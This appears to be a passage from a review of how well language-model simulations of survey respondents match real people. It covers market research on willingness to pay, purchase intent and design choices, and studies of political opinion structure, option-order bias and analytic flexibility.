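Every system described so far depends on how closely simulated answers resemble real ones, and market researchers have compared the two directly. Simulations often predict fairly closely what people would pay for a familiar feature and which of several product ideas they like best. They are less accurate for new features, differences between customer groups and visual design. They can also match the spread of people's answers while ranking the products badly, or the reverse.

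### Toothpaste, laptops and tablets

In *Using LLMs for Market Research*, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025) put nearly identical conjoint questions to people and language models. Two of the three work at Microsoft, which makes one of the laptops in the study and sells access to OpenAI's models. In April 2024, about 300 US adults answered each of five surveys on toothpaste, laptops or tablets. In each of 12 tasks, they chose between two products and then said whether they would buy the one they had picked. The researchers also showed GPT-3.5 Turbo every possible pair of products, at least 50 times each, and told it to answer as a randomly selected shopper. They fitted a logit model to both sets of answers.

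A pilot in March 2023 had looked promising. An older GPT model's answers implied that shoppers would pay $3.40 for fluoride in toothpaste, compared with $3.27 in an earlier survey of people. The figures for aluminium-free deodorant were further apart, at $0.91 from the model and $1.97 from the survey.

In the main surveys, the model's estimates of willingness to pay for laptop storage and memory were 64% to 90% of people's. Other estimates were far off. People would pay $2.60 for fluoride in toothpaste, but the model's estimate was $8.20, even though the tubes cost at most $2.99. The same model's estimate was less than $5 when the prompts described only brand, price and fluoride. Adding flavours to the survey seems to have nearly doubled that estimate, though it hardly changed what people would pay for fluoride.

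The model's estimates were least accurate for features that barely exist yet. Its answers implied that shoppers would welcome toothpaste flavoured with cucumber or pancake, while people would have wanted about $7 off to accept pancake instead of mint. Its estimate for a built-in laptop projector was $1,074, about three times the human figure. GPT-4o's estimate was $333, close to the human figure, so part of the error was specific to the older model. On other attributes, the six models tested gave conflicting estimates, sometimes even on whether a MacBook was worth more than a Microsoft Surface.

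In the 2025 version of their paper, Brand and colleagues called the estimates "realistic and comparable" to those from human studies. They revised the abstract in April 2026 to say that the estimates are sometimes comparable but "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed". The figures in the 2025 version already supported the more cautious wording.

### Training on earlier surveys

A company that has surveyed its customers before can train a model further on their answers, which is called fine-tuning. Brand and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 3,600 choices from a survey of existing products, written as example questions and answers, then asked it about products with new features.

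Training helped within a product category. After training on ordinary toothpaste, the model correctly predicted that people would dislike both new flavours, although it estimated the discount for pancake at $2.40 instead of $7. After training on ordinary laptops, its estimate for the projector was very close to people's.

These results cover only three new features. People in the toothpaste survey used for training preferred mint to both strawberry and cinnamon, so the model may have learned only that people prefer mint to any other flavor. An analyst could have guessed that from the old survey. The projector is stronger evidence because nothing in the laptop survey resembled it, but GPT-4o did about as well without extra training.

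Fine-tuning did not carry over to another category. A model trained on laptops became less accurate about the brand, storage and memory of tablets, and it wrongly implied that people would pay less for a larger tablet.

It did not capture differences between customers either. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 greatly exaggerated the effect of income. Real people earning less than $50,000 declined to buy either laptop in 49% of tasks, and those earning more than $150,000 did so in 47%. The simulated rates were 95% and 34%. The paper also estimates that simulated high earners would pay $99.60 for an extra gigabyte of memory, compared with $19.40 for real ones. But the $99.60 is not a meaningful amount, because it comes from dividing by a fitted price weight that was positive for this simulated group. A positive weight means that a higher price made a laptop more attractive.

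When the researchers included income and gender in the training data, the model instead understated the difference between men and women. In the real survey, men valued a MacBook at $50 less than a Surface, and women valued it at $249 more. The fine-tuned model's figures were $45 more for men and $57 more for women. Tigre and Souto found a similar pattern in the Twin-2K-500 data, where simulated answers to pricing questions passed their checks for the whole sample but not for targeted subgroups.

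Richer descriptions of respondents may help here too. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) examined how much money people would want in return for giving up various goods. It found that background information beyond demographics significantly improved a model's predictions. Changing the temperature or prompting strategy made little difference, and accuracy still varied between goods and groups. Another option is to pool simulated and human conjoint data statistically, as in *Large Language Models for Market Research*.

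Newer models also give high valuations. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose one room from each of 240 pairs of Hong Kong hotel rooms on a user's behalf. The choices generally implied a higher willingness to pay than a 2015 study of real guests had found, though the researchers treat that study as a reference point, not the right answer. Describing the user as a business traveller raised willingness to pay, and describing them as a student on a budget lowered it. Four smaller models gave unusable results, often picking whichever room came first or favouring higher prices.

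### Money now or later

Many purchases involve paying now for a later benefit. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2024) tested this trade-off on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. Asked in 22 languages, the models chose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger amount 1 to 36 months later, at yearly interest rates from 5% to 200%.

GPT-3.5 chose to wait in 22% of cases and GPT-4 in 16%. GPT-3.5 was about as likely to wait for 5% interest as for 200%, which is unlike any human pattern. For GPT-4, Goli and Singh estimated a yearly discount rate δ, which sets the present value of a reward r that arrives after d months:

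value = r / (1 + δ)^(d/12)

With rewards in Danish kroner, the annual discount rate δ was 129%, while two studies of people in Denmark had found 25% and 28%. A reward of 1,000 kroner a year from now is worth 437 kroner today at a rate of 129%, and 781 kroner at 28%.

GPT-4 chose the later reward in 34.5% of cases when asked to explain its reasoning first, so the measured preference depended heavily on the answer format. Even then, its discount rates were higher than people's. Both models were more patient in languages such as German, which can describe the future in the present tense, and earlier research had found the same pattern among speakers of these languages. The models therefore reproduced a difference between groups but got the overall level of patience badly wrong.

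### From a sentence to a rating

Before developing a product, companies often show people a description of it and ask how likely they would be to buy it, on a scale from 1 to 5. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) simulated 57 such surveys about personal-care products. The original surveys had 9,300 US participants in total. The researchers work at Colgate-Palmolive, which sells such products, and at PyMC Labs, a consultancy that did the work for Colgate.

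Researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each participant's demographics and a picture of the product description. When asked for a numerical rating, the models nearly always answered 3, while most people had answered 4 or 5. The researchers therefore had the models reply in a sentence or two, then converted the text into a rating, a method they call semantic similarity rating.

The conversion uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers wrote five reference statements, one for each rating, ranging from an unlikely purchase to a likely one. They then measured the similarity γ between the reply and each statement, using the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The probability of rating r is

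p(r) = (γ_r − γ_min) / Σ_s (γ_s − γ_min)

where γ_min is the lowest of the five similarities. Suppose a reply has similarities of 0.52, 0.55, 0.60, 0.68 and 0.65 to the statements for ratings 1 to 5. Subtracting 0.52 leaves 0, 0.03, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.13, which add up to 0.40. The reply therefore counts as 7.5% of a 2, 20% of a 3, 40% of a 4 and 32.5% of a 5. Without the subtraction, all five ratings would get between 17% and 23%, because sentences about buying a product resemble one another whatever their conclusion.

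The researchers repeated this with six sets of reference statements, averaged the results for each reply, and then averaged over all simulated participants. They had adjusted the statements by hand for these 57 surveys, so the method may be less accurate on others. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), a follow-up on the method, reports that accuracy varies between subject areas and lists a comparison with human survey data as the critical next step.

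### What "90% of human reliability" means

Maier and colleagues report that the method reaches 90% of human test–retest reliability. This figure describes how well the method ranks products, not the share of answers it gets right. The researchers randomly split the participants in each survey in half and correlated the 57 average ratings from one half with those from the other. They then correlated the first half's averages with the simulated ones. After 2,000 random splits, they divided the average human–simulated correlation by the average human–human correlation and called the result correlation attainment.

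The ordinary correlation between GPT-4o's average ratings and people's was 0.72, so the simulation accounted for about half of the variation between products. The score can exceed 100% because, as with repeated conjoint choices, a simulation can agree with people more than they agree with each other. If the two halves of the human sample correlated at 0.7, a simulation that gave each product's true average rating would correlate with either half at √0.7, or 0.84, and score 120%.

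The simulation also exaggerated differences between products. Its average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.31 across the 57 products, compared with 0.1 or 0.2 for people (the paper gives both figures). The researchers consider the wider spread useful for telling products apart, but it would mislead a company that used the size of those differences to forecast demand.

### A matching distribution with the wrong ranking

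Maier and colleagues also ran the simulation without any demographic information. The table compares results with and without this information, for simulations that used pictures of the products and the average of all six sets of reference statements. Similarity is 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of human and simulated ratings, so identical distributions score 1.

| Model and method | Similarity of distributions | Correlation attainment | Average rating (people: 4.0) |
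|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, number only | 0.26 | 81.7% | 2.96 |
| GPT-4o, semantic similarity | 0.88 | 90.2% | 3.77 |
| Gemini, number only | 0.39 | 80.2% | 3.17 |
| Gemini, semantic similarity | 0.80 | 90.6% | 3.51 |
| Gemini, semantic similarity, no demographics | 0.91 | 15.5% | 3.94 |

When Gemini was given no demographics, its ratings had the most realistic distribution in the table but contained almost no information about which products people preferred. Even with the best set of reference statements, attainment was only 50%. This can happen because people rated all 57 products similarly, so a simulation that gives every product the same mix of mostly 4s and 5s will closely match each survey's distribution without showing which products people prefer.

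The numerical ratings, by contrast, had the wrong average and hardly any spread, but the occasional 2 or 4 went to the right products often enough to rank them fairly well.

Semantic similarity rating can also produce a realistic spread of ratings when the simulated people all give the same answer. If every simulated participant gave the reply in the worked example, the survey would still show a mixture of 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s. Because the spread comes partly from the conversion formula, a close match to the spread of real ratings is weak evidence that the model has captured disagreement between customers. Average simulated ratings followed real people's fairly well across age and income groups, but not across genders or regions.

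### Reasons and purchases

Simulated customers also explain their ratings, and Maier and colleagues found these explanations more detailed than people's. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026) checked whether such reasons are the right ones. The researchers, who work at the company Kairosity, had 94 Indian women rate three sunscreen concepts and explain their ratings. They coded each explanation for reasons such as price, trust in the evidence and fit with a daily routine, and recorded whether each reason favoured or discouraged a purchase.

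The coded human reasons substantially improved predictions of purchase intent. Simulated reasons sounded plausible but often repeated selling points from the product description. A company could therefore correctly predict that a sunscreen will do badly but fix the wrong problem, for example by cutting the price when customers doubted the safety claims.

None of these studies compared simulated answers with purchases. *How Colgate Replaced a $50k Survey with 8 Prompts*, a post on the newsletter hugobowne, describes the Colgate result as a match with "real human purchasing behaviour", but the surveys asked only what people thought they would buy. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.60 between average ratings from real Amazon customers and simulated ones across 120 products. But its simulated buyers were given the text of real reviews, so the test shows that models can turn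 a written opinion into a star rating, which is much easier than predicting the opinion.

*Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) has a more suitable design. Its personas describe households' grocery shopping over 39 weeks, and the test compares simulated purchases with what the same households bought in the next 14 weeks. It also includes a baseline that fills baskets from past purchase rates without a language model. Many households buy much the same things every week, so a simulation has to beat this baseline to be useful.

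### Choosing between designs

Design teams often show people two or more versions of a screen, logo or text and ask which they prefer. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, simulated 29 such studies, which had 78 tasks and 2,073 participants in total. All three are affiliated with UXtweak, whose platform hosted the original studies. The company therefore has a commercial interest in human testing, whereas the interest in most studies of simulated customers is in simulation.

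In the main version, GPT-4.1 received the images and a description of the whole audience, and wrote the answers of 20 participants at a time. The distribution of choices differed significantly from people's in 44% of tasks, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Simulated and real participants had the same favourite design in 53% of tasks. Between them, the simulated participants chose an average of 2.6 different options per task, so random guessing would have found people's favourite in perhaps 40% of tasks. With only 78 tasks, the 53% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the simulation was at best modestly better than guessing.

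GPT-5.2, a newer model that reasons before answering, picked the same favourite as people in 65% of tasks. Kuric and colleagues conclude that the newer model brought no real improvement, but their sample is too small to establish this. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the data are compatible with anything from a slight decline to a gain of nearly 30 percentage points. The studies also averaged only about 70 participants, so people's favourite might change in some tasks if a company repeated the test.

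The models' explanations suggest why visual designs are difficult for them. The models praised buttons that were identical in every version and cited general qualities such as clarity. People more often compared the versions or described how a design made them feel. The simulated participants never disliked all the options or complained about unfamiliar wording.

### Why some simulations vary too much and others too little

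GPT-4.1's choices were on average more evenly spread than people's, while GPT-4o's numerical ratings of personal-care products were almost all the same. The design study by Kuric and colleagues suggests that the difference comes largely from how researchers ask. They measured spread by entropy, rescaled so that an even split scores 1. Average entropy was 0.86 for people (equivalent to a split of about 72 to 28 between two designs), 0.93 for GPT-4.1 when it answered for 20 people at a time (about 65 to 35), and 0.28 when it answered for one described individual per conversation (about 95 to 5).

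When a model writes 20 answers in one reply, it can produce a mixed set because its context includes a description of a varied audience and the answers it has already written. In separate conversations, it gives the most likely answer each time, and small differences between personas seldom change that answer. The numerical ratings also came from one persona at a time, with 3 as the safe choice. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 barely changed the spread of the 20-person answers, so random variation in the model's output was not the main source of that spread.

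When the model answered for individuals, its distribution of choices differed significantly from people's in 91% of tasks, compared with 44% when it answered for an audience described in detail. Removing the details from the audience description raised that figure only to 46%. A more even spread of choices is therefore not evidence that the model can predict who in the audience would prefer which design.

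### Heating a home

*Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar, 2025) tested predictions of individual choices about household energy. In a survey from October 2023 to April 2024, 561 people in the UK made six choices in each of three experiments, which covered heating systems, insulation and similar improvements, and ownership of the equipment. Every choice had three options. The language models predicted the sixth choice, and they could not have seen the answers in training because the survey was unpublished.

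The table shows the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model and the best of the four tested, with different information in the prompt.

| Information about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Home only | 47% |
| Home and demographics | 47% |
| Home and attitudes | 43% |
| Home and five earlier choices | 77% |
| All of these | 72% |

Random guessing would score 33%, and a mixed logit model scored 60%. The other three language models reached at most 51%, even when given the earlier choices.

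The 77% shows that DeepSeek-R1 can learn from a person's previous answers, but 47% is the relevant figure when the model has no previous answers from that person. The 77% also needs comparing with a rule that repeats each person's most common choice, because someone who chose a heat pump five times will probably choose one again. The scores for random guessing and the mixed logit don't show how well that rule would do.

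The simulated choices were also biased against gas boilers and against leaving a home unimproved, probably because the models' training favours socially approved answers. When the prompt described only the home, DeepSeek-R1 predicted individuals' choices better than the small model Llama 3.1 (47% against 42%), but its distribution of choices was further from people's. Adding the five earlier choices removed most of this gap, though the two distributions still differed significantly.

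### Which product decisions would change

An error in estimated willingness to pay matters when a feature's cost falls between the estimate and what people would actually pay. If a built-in projector adds $500 to the cost of a laptop, GPT-3.5's estimate of $1,074 would justify including it, while people's valuation would not. Underestimating the value of laptop memory by 10% to 36% would change the decision only if the cost fell within the narrow gap between the two values. Errors about customer groups affect marketing more than product design. The fine-tuned model's estimates would support the same MacBook campaign for men and women, although only the women in the survey valued the brand above its rival.

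GPT-4's impatience would distort decisions about products that save money over time. Suppose an efficient fridge costs 2,000 kroner more than an ordinary one and saves 1,000 kroner a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 28%, the savings are worth about 3,270 kroner today, so the customer buys it. At GPT-4's rate of 129%, they are worth about 780 kroner, so a manufacturer relying on its answers would wrongly conclude that nobody wants the fridge. The bias against gas boilers would instead lead a heating company or a government to overestimate demand for heat pumps.

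Whether the spread of ratings matters depends on the rule a company uses. A company that develops every idea with an average above 3.5 would reject nearly all 57 personal-care products if it used GPT-4o's numerical ratings, even though those ratings rank the products fairly well. If it used Gemini's ratings without demographics, it would approve nearly all of them, so the ratings would give it little help in choosing among them. In design tests, an artificially even vote could lead a team to think the choice doesn't matter and follow its own taste.

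Maier and colleagues, Brand and colleagues, and *TwinStore* (2026), which describes a simulated shop, propose using simulations to narrow down ideas before testing the best ones on people. If ratings are normally distributed and the correlation between simulated and human ratings is 0.72, the product people like most would be among the simulation's top ten out of 57 about five times in six. With the correlation of 0.14 that Gemini reached without demographics, it would be there about one time in four.

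When a company screens products by simulation, the human test will reveal the error if the simulation overrates pancake toothpaste, but if it underrates a good product, nobody tests that product and the company never learns of the error. Including a few randomly chosen rejects in each human test would show how often good products are missed.

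## Policy trade-offs and the structure of political beliefs

Most policies are packages, so a simulation used to predict support for them needs the right joint distribution of opinions (which views people hold together), not just the right averages. A simulation can get every average right and still wrongly predict which package people prefer. Research from 2026 suggests that simulated respondents match average opinions much better than they match the joint distribution. Their answers follow party and demographics too closely.

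### Six political experiments repeated with simulated people

In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six published conjoint experiments with simulated respondents. The topics were climate migration, global climate agreements, immigration, housing and, in two studies, candidates for political office. Several experiments covered more than one country, office or group of respondents, giving 13 setups in total.

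Each simulated respondent was based on a real participant. The prompt contained that person's demographics (for example, a 35-year-old Californian man with a college education, a middle income and centrist politics), an explanation of the study, an example and the same pair of profiles that the participant had seen. The researchers also told the models that a valid answer always exists, because one model's safeguards had wrongly treated the immigration survey as promoting discrimination. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). The researchers avoided more expensive reasoning models, so their results don't show what the best models of 2026 can do.

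They compared the simulated and human choices in four ways.

| Measure | What it compares | Condition for passing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellinger distance | How often each attribute level appears among the chosen profiles | Below 0.3 | All passed |
| Pearson correlation | The same frequencies, across all levels | Above 0.7 | All passed |
| Wasserstein distance | Whole chosen profiles | No larger than chance would produce | 121 of 165 runs failed |
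| Weighted F1 score | Each simulated person's choices and the real person's | Above 0.7 | None passed |

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total change, counted in attributes, that would turn the profiles people chose into those the model chose. The F1 score measures accuracy, accounting for both missed and false predictions.

The first two tests are very easy to pass. Suppose 62% of the train tickets that people choose are fast and 38% are slow. If a respondent chose by tossing a coin, half of the chosen tickets would be fast, and the Hellinger distance between the two distributions would be only 0.09. Part of the correlation also comes from the number of levels in each attribute. Each level of a two-level attribute makes up about half of the chosen profiles, and each level of a ten-level attribute about a tenth, whoever is choosing.

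The estimated attribute effects are better evidence about averages. Simulated and human effects usually had the same sign, and they correlated strongly for immigration and climate agreements, though simulated choices about immigrants barely helped the recommender systems described earlier. The sizes of the effects were less accurate, with a typical error often above 5 percentage points, the median effect size in well-known conjoint experiments. Effects within subgroups matched less well than overall effects.

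Results on the two harder tests also need careful interpretation. People repeat their own conjoint choices only about 77% of the time, so 0.7 is a demanding standard for individuals. A model can fail the Wasserstein test because it exaggerates the effect of one attribute, so a failure doesn't prove that it combined attributes wrongly. A pass is also weak evidence, because in 12 of the 13 setups most of the chosen profiles appeared only a few times. In the other setup, climate agreements, each chosen profile appeared about 12 times on average, and all five models failed.

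The models' training data may also have included descriptions of these experiments, so Hung and colleagues treat the agreement they found as an upper limit on what to expect from a new study.

### Matching averages, wrong package

Suppose a government asks residents to choose among four versions of a carbon tax. The tax can be high or low, and the money can go back to households or pay for railways.

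| Favourite package | Real residents | Simulated residents |
|---|---|---|
| High tax, money returned | 40% | 20% |
| High tax, railways | 10% | 30% |
| Low tax, money returned | 15% | 35% |
| Low tax, railways | 35% | 15% |
| **All high-tax packages** | **50%** | **50%** |
| **All packages returning the money** | **55%** | **55%** |

The simulation matches both averages exactly, but it would lead the government to choose a low tax with the money returned, which only 15% of real residents prefer. The most popular package among real residents, a high tax with the money returned, comes third in the simulation. In this example, most people who accept a high tax want the money back, a connection the averages don't show. Since the averages already match, adjusting the simulated sample to match them would change nothing.

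### How far one opinion predicts another

Political scientists use the term *constraint* for the degree to which one opinion predicts another. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that constraint is weak in the general public and found mostly among people who follow politics closely. For example, someone may want higher taxes and tougher policing without noticing that the parties rarely offer both.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. They estimated the correlation between answers to each pair of questions, using a method suited to ordered answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree", then summarised these correlations in two ways.

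One is the share of variation explained by the first principal component, the single weighted sum of answers that captures as much of the variation as possible. In American politics it often resembles a left–right scale. If all k questions correlate equally at r, the share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With 52 questions, a correlation of 0.1 gives a share of 12%, and a correlation of 0.3 gives 31%.

The other measure, effective dependence, uses the determinant of the table of correlations. The determinant is 1 when no answer helps predict another, and 0 when at least one answer follows exactly from the rest. For two questions with correlation r, it is 1 − r². Unlike the first component, the determinant also reflects smaller clusters, such as two questions about guns that correlate with each other and with nothing else.

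The simulated people's political beliefs showed substantially more constraint than real people's, meaning that their opinions on one issue better predicted their opinions on others. Holding demographic traits constant reduced constraint far more among the simulated people than among real people, so much of the excess came from the personas. The models also exaggerated the main dimension of disagreement and missed secondary ones.

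*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared simulated and human answers to three US surveys. Opinions on separate issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated in the simulations as among people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in human ones. The highest figures came from GPT-6.1-Sol, the one frontier model tested. It answered all of a persona's questions in a single call, while the two smaller models answered each question separately, so part of its extra consistency may come from this difference in format.

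Excess constraint, meaning that simulated respondents' opinions correlate more strongly than people's, matters when a package needs people to accept every part. Suppose 65% of voters support each of two measures. If the two opinions correlate at 0.1 among real voters, about 45% support both. If they correlate at 0.4, as they might in a simulation, about 51% do. A government relying on the simulation would expect a narrow majority for a package that most voters would reject.

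### Typical answers instead of individual ones

Suchecki and Florès (2026) offer an explanation for this pattern in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They built simulated copies of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents in 28 countries and put 15 of the survey's attitude questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini.

The simulated copies' answers correlated at 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini) with the estimated typical answer for people with the same profile, compared with 0.44 for real people's answers. The copies' answers correlated less with those of the specific people they copied, at 0.28 and 0.26. The models are therefore better described as estimating what someone with a given profile would usually think than as imitating a particular person.

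Many people's answers differ from what is typical for their profile, and these differences partly weaken the link between their views on one issue and another. Without them, answers vary in fewer ways. The researchers estimated that people's answers varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, out of a possible 15, and the models' answers along about five. Asking the models again did not restore the missing variety, because the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation among people that their profiles don't explain.

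Random answers can hide overly strong correlations between a model's answers. If each answer has a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half of its variation is noise, a true correlation of 0.4 shrinks to 0.2. Raising a model's temperature therefore brings its correlations closer to people's, but only because it adds noise. When Bang and colleagues tried this and similar remedies on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, simulated people changed sides on an issue between two surveys 15% to 18% of the time, compared with 8% for real people over ten days.

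Their own method gives each persona lasting differences from others in the same party. It randomly assigns a level of interest in politics, a set of values and, for less engaged personas, issues on which they are more liberal or conservative than their party. It then makes each persona's answers more consistent and adjusts the totals to match published results by party. On one survey, with reliability near the human level, Qwen's correlation error was 1.65 with this method and 2.15 with the best alternative. Two samples of real people differed by 1.10, so the method removed about half of the error above that level. It worked less well on GPT-6.1-Sol, where another method had a lower error once both matched the published results by party.

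### What the baselines are allowed to see

How a simulation compares with a simpler baseline depends on what information each receives. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested two Claude and two Llama models on 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. The models received a person's demographics and the question, while the baselines used real answers from half of each survey's respondents. The study scored every method on the other half.

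The simplest baseline ignored demographics and always gave the most common answer. A lookup table gave the most common answer among people with the same demographics, or in a broader group when there were too few exact matches. Logistic regression and a random forest learned how each demographic fact relates to the answers.

On the American survey, the best language model predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly, the same as the lookup table, while logistic regression reached 62.2%. On the worldwide survey, where many questions have ten possible answers, the best model scored 27.7% and the lookup table 38.8%. Giving partial credit for near misses did not put the models ahead.

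An organisation that already has thousands of answers to a question therefore has no reason to predict individuals' answers with a language model prompted this way. In a cold start, no answers have been collected, so there is no lookup table to use. A model that predicts as well as a lookup table without being shown any of the survey's answers could then be a useful prior. However, the models may have learned these long-published results in training.

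In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) ran a similar comparison on a less familiar survey. In 2020, 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about their work performance, engagement and attitudes to change at work. The researchers gave 37 language models 11 facts about each of 100 of these employees. They scored the simulated answers from 0 to 1 on how well they reproduced the spread of answers, the correlations between them, the consistency of each scale, the links between the three topics and the differences between groups.

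| Source of the answers | Survey answers it had seen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model | None | 0.81 |
| Copula fitted to other employees | Those of the other 163 people | 0.82 |
| The same 100 employees | Their own | 0.89 |
| Copula fitted to everyone | Those of all 263 people | 0.94 |

A Gaussian copula is a statistical model that records how often people give each answer and how strongly the answers correlate, then generates new sets of answers with the same properties. It contains no language model and, in this version, no demographics. The last row uses answers generated for all 263 employees, not just the 100. That copula scored better than the 100 real employees because it was fitted to the full sample used as the standard, while the 100 differ from that sample by chance. This is why a baseline must not be fitted to the people used for scoring. *Probable but Not Valid*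 (2026), a related audit, uses a baseline built only from how often other respondents gave each answer.

The gap of 0.01 between the best language model and the fair copula is too small to rank them. Their order also depends on the weight given to each part of the score. With more weight on the links between subjects and on group differences, the language model leads by 0.80 to 0.70. It was the best of 37 on this dataset, which probably inflates its score a little.

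Even high-scoring simulations were easy to recognise. For the median model, a simple classifier shown one real and one simulated questionnaire would pick out the simulated one about 99% of the time. The simulated answers were also too coherent, although the questionnaires were not about politics. On a standard test, 67% of pairs of related scales in the simulated answers overlapped too much to count as measuring separate things, compared with 33% in people's answers.

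*Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026) tested 15 models against seven social surveys. It found clear limits when the prompt contained little information, and preliminary evidence that training on a subject area makes the patterns in the generated data more realistic.

### The order of the answers

Some agreement between models and people has nothing to do with opinions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, without any personas. They shuffled the answers and measured how often each model picked the one labelled "A":

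A-bias = P(model picks "A") − 1/k

where k is the number of options. Every model had a substantial bias.

Suppose a model picks "A" 80% of the time in a two-option question, regardless of the text. The survey would then show 80% support if "support" is listed first and 20% if "oppose" is. Averaging over both orders removes this bias, but the resulting 50% tells us nothing about opinion, even though it would look accurate for an evenly divided public.

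In the study, the models' answers to most questions were nearly evenly spread across the options after averaging over different option orders, and the models seemed to "represent" whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and instruction training brought only the largest models' answers closer to the census data.

Option order affects newer models less, but it still changes some of their answers. Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the options and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 9.8% of its answers on the American survey and 14.3% on the worldwide one. When they repeated the American prompt with the order unchanged, only 1.1% of answers changed. Researchers can reduce the problem by averaging answers over different orders, but they then need to check that the averaged answers still differ between questions the way people's do.

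### Choosing the simulation that happens to match

Option order is one of many choices a researcher makes, and *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) showed how much such choices matter. Cummins simulated 85 people who had completed two psychological scales, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on their feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. He did this in 252 ways, varying the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the demographic details, and whether the questions were asked together or separately.

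Among the real participants, the two scales correlated at 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The closest estimate, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1. That model's estimate fell to −0.18 at a temperature of 1.5 and to 0.00 at 0.5. Settings that ranked individuals more accurately on either scale did not estimate the correlation better, and for one scale they did significantly worse.

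The human figure is uncertain too, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.45. When Cummins split the 85 people in half at random, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, about as much as a typical simulation differed from a human half. This makes false matches easy to find. In 99.7% of the splits, at least one simulation came closer to one half of the people than the other half did, though in an average split fewer than half of the simulations did.

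The danger extends to well-known results. The 2022 study that introduced silicon samples compared how strongly pairs of survey variables are associated in real and simulated data, and found a match of 0.72. Cummins repeated the test in 66 alternative versions. In the 53 that gave usable results, the match ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

Cummins recommends choosing the measure of success in advance, picking the settings on part of the human data and testing them on the rest. In a trial of this procedure, the settings that did best on half of the 85 people estimated the correlation almost perfectly (0.169, against a true figure of 0.165), but on the other half they gave −0.02 when the true figure was 0.357. In the repeated silicon-sample test, which had 500 people, the match fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

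Criteria fixed in advance can still be easy to meet. Hung and colleagues registered a Hellinger threshold of 0.3 before their study, but a coin toss could pass it. They also found that switching models often changed the estimated effects by more than sampling error, while changing the temperature usually mattered less.

### When averages or directions might be enough

Defenders of simulation can reply that many decisions don't require realistic individuals or belief systems. A campaign may only want to know which of several messages works best, and a ministry whether a change would raise or lower support.

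There is good evidence for this view. Cummins describes a study by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 simulated 70 US survey experiments with 476 measured effects. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. In the Lithuanian survey, changing a persona from a non-manager to a manager moved answers in the same direction as the real difference between the two groups in 99.6% of comparisons, and by about the right amount. When asked for a distribution of answers, the best models in Chen and colleagues' benchmark also came close to the overall results of the American survey. Simulations are less reliable at predicting recent poll percentages, which they often miss by wide margins.

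A simulation can reproduce the pattern of effects but overstate their size, which matters when a decision depends on the size. Bang and colleagues simulated an experiment in which people read news-style texts about topics such as crime or health care and then rated government spending. Qwen reproduced the pattern of effects well, with a correlation of 0.85. But the texts moved simulated people by an average of 0.64 standard deviations on the topic they covered, compared with 0.10 for real people. A group could have used the simulation to choose the most persuasive of these texts, but would have wasted its money if it had used the simulation to decide whether to pay for a campaign that needed to move opinion by 0.3 standard deviations. Personas with lasting individual differences reduced the simulated effect to between 0.39 and 0.48, which was still too high.

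Simulated averages are riskier to rely on for separate groups than for the whole population. Chen and colleagues looked for the group that held each attitude most strongly, as a campaign might when choosing whom to target. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong group in 50% of American comparisons and 72% of worldwide ones. In 28% of the worldwide comparisons, it showed a gap between groups of at least 25 percentage points where the real gap was at most 10.

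Those rates probably overstate the problem, because the researchers simulated only about 100 people per question but measured the real gaps in the full surveys. Each of the seven political groups therefore had only about 14 simulated people. Even if the true share were 50% in every group, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 36 points between the highest and lowest groups.

The largest errors are too big to be due to chance. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulations. In a sample of this size, chance would account for about 6%. A party using such a simulation would conclude that trust in banks divides the left from the right, and might campaign on the issue even though the real division is very small.

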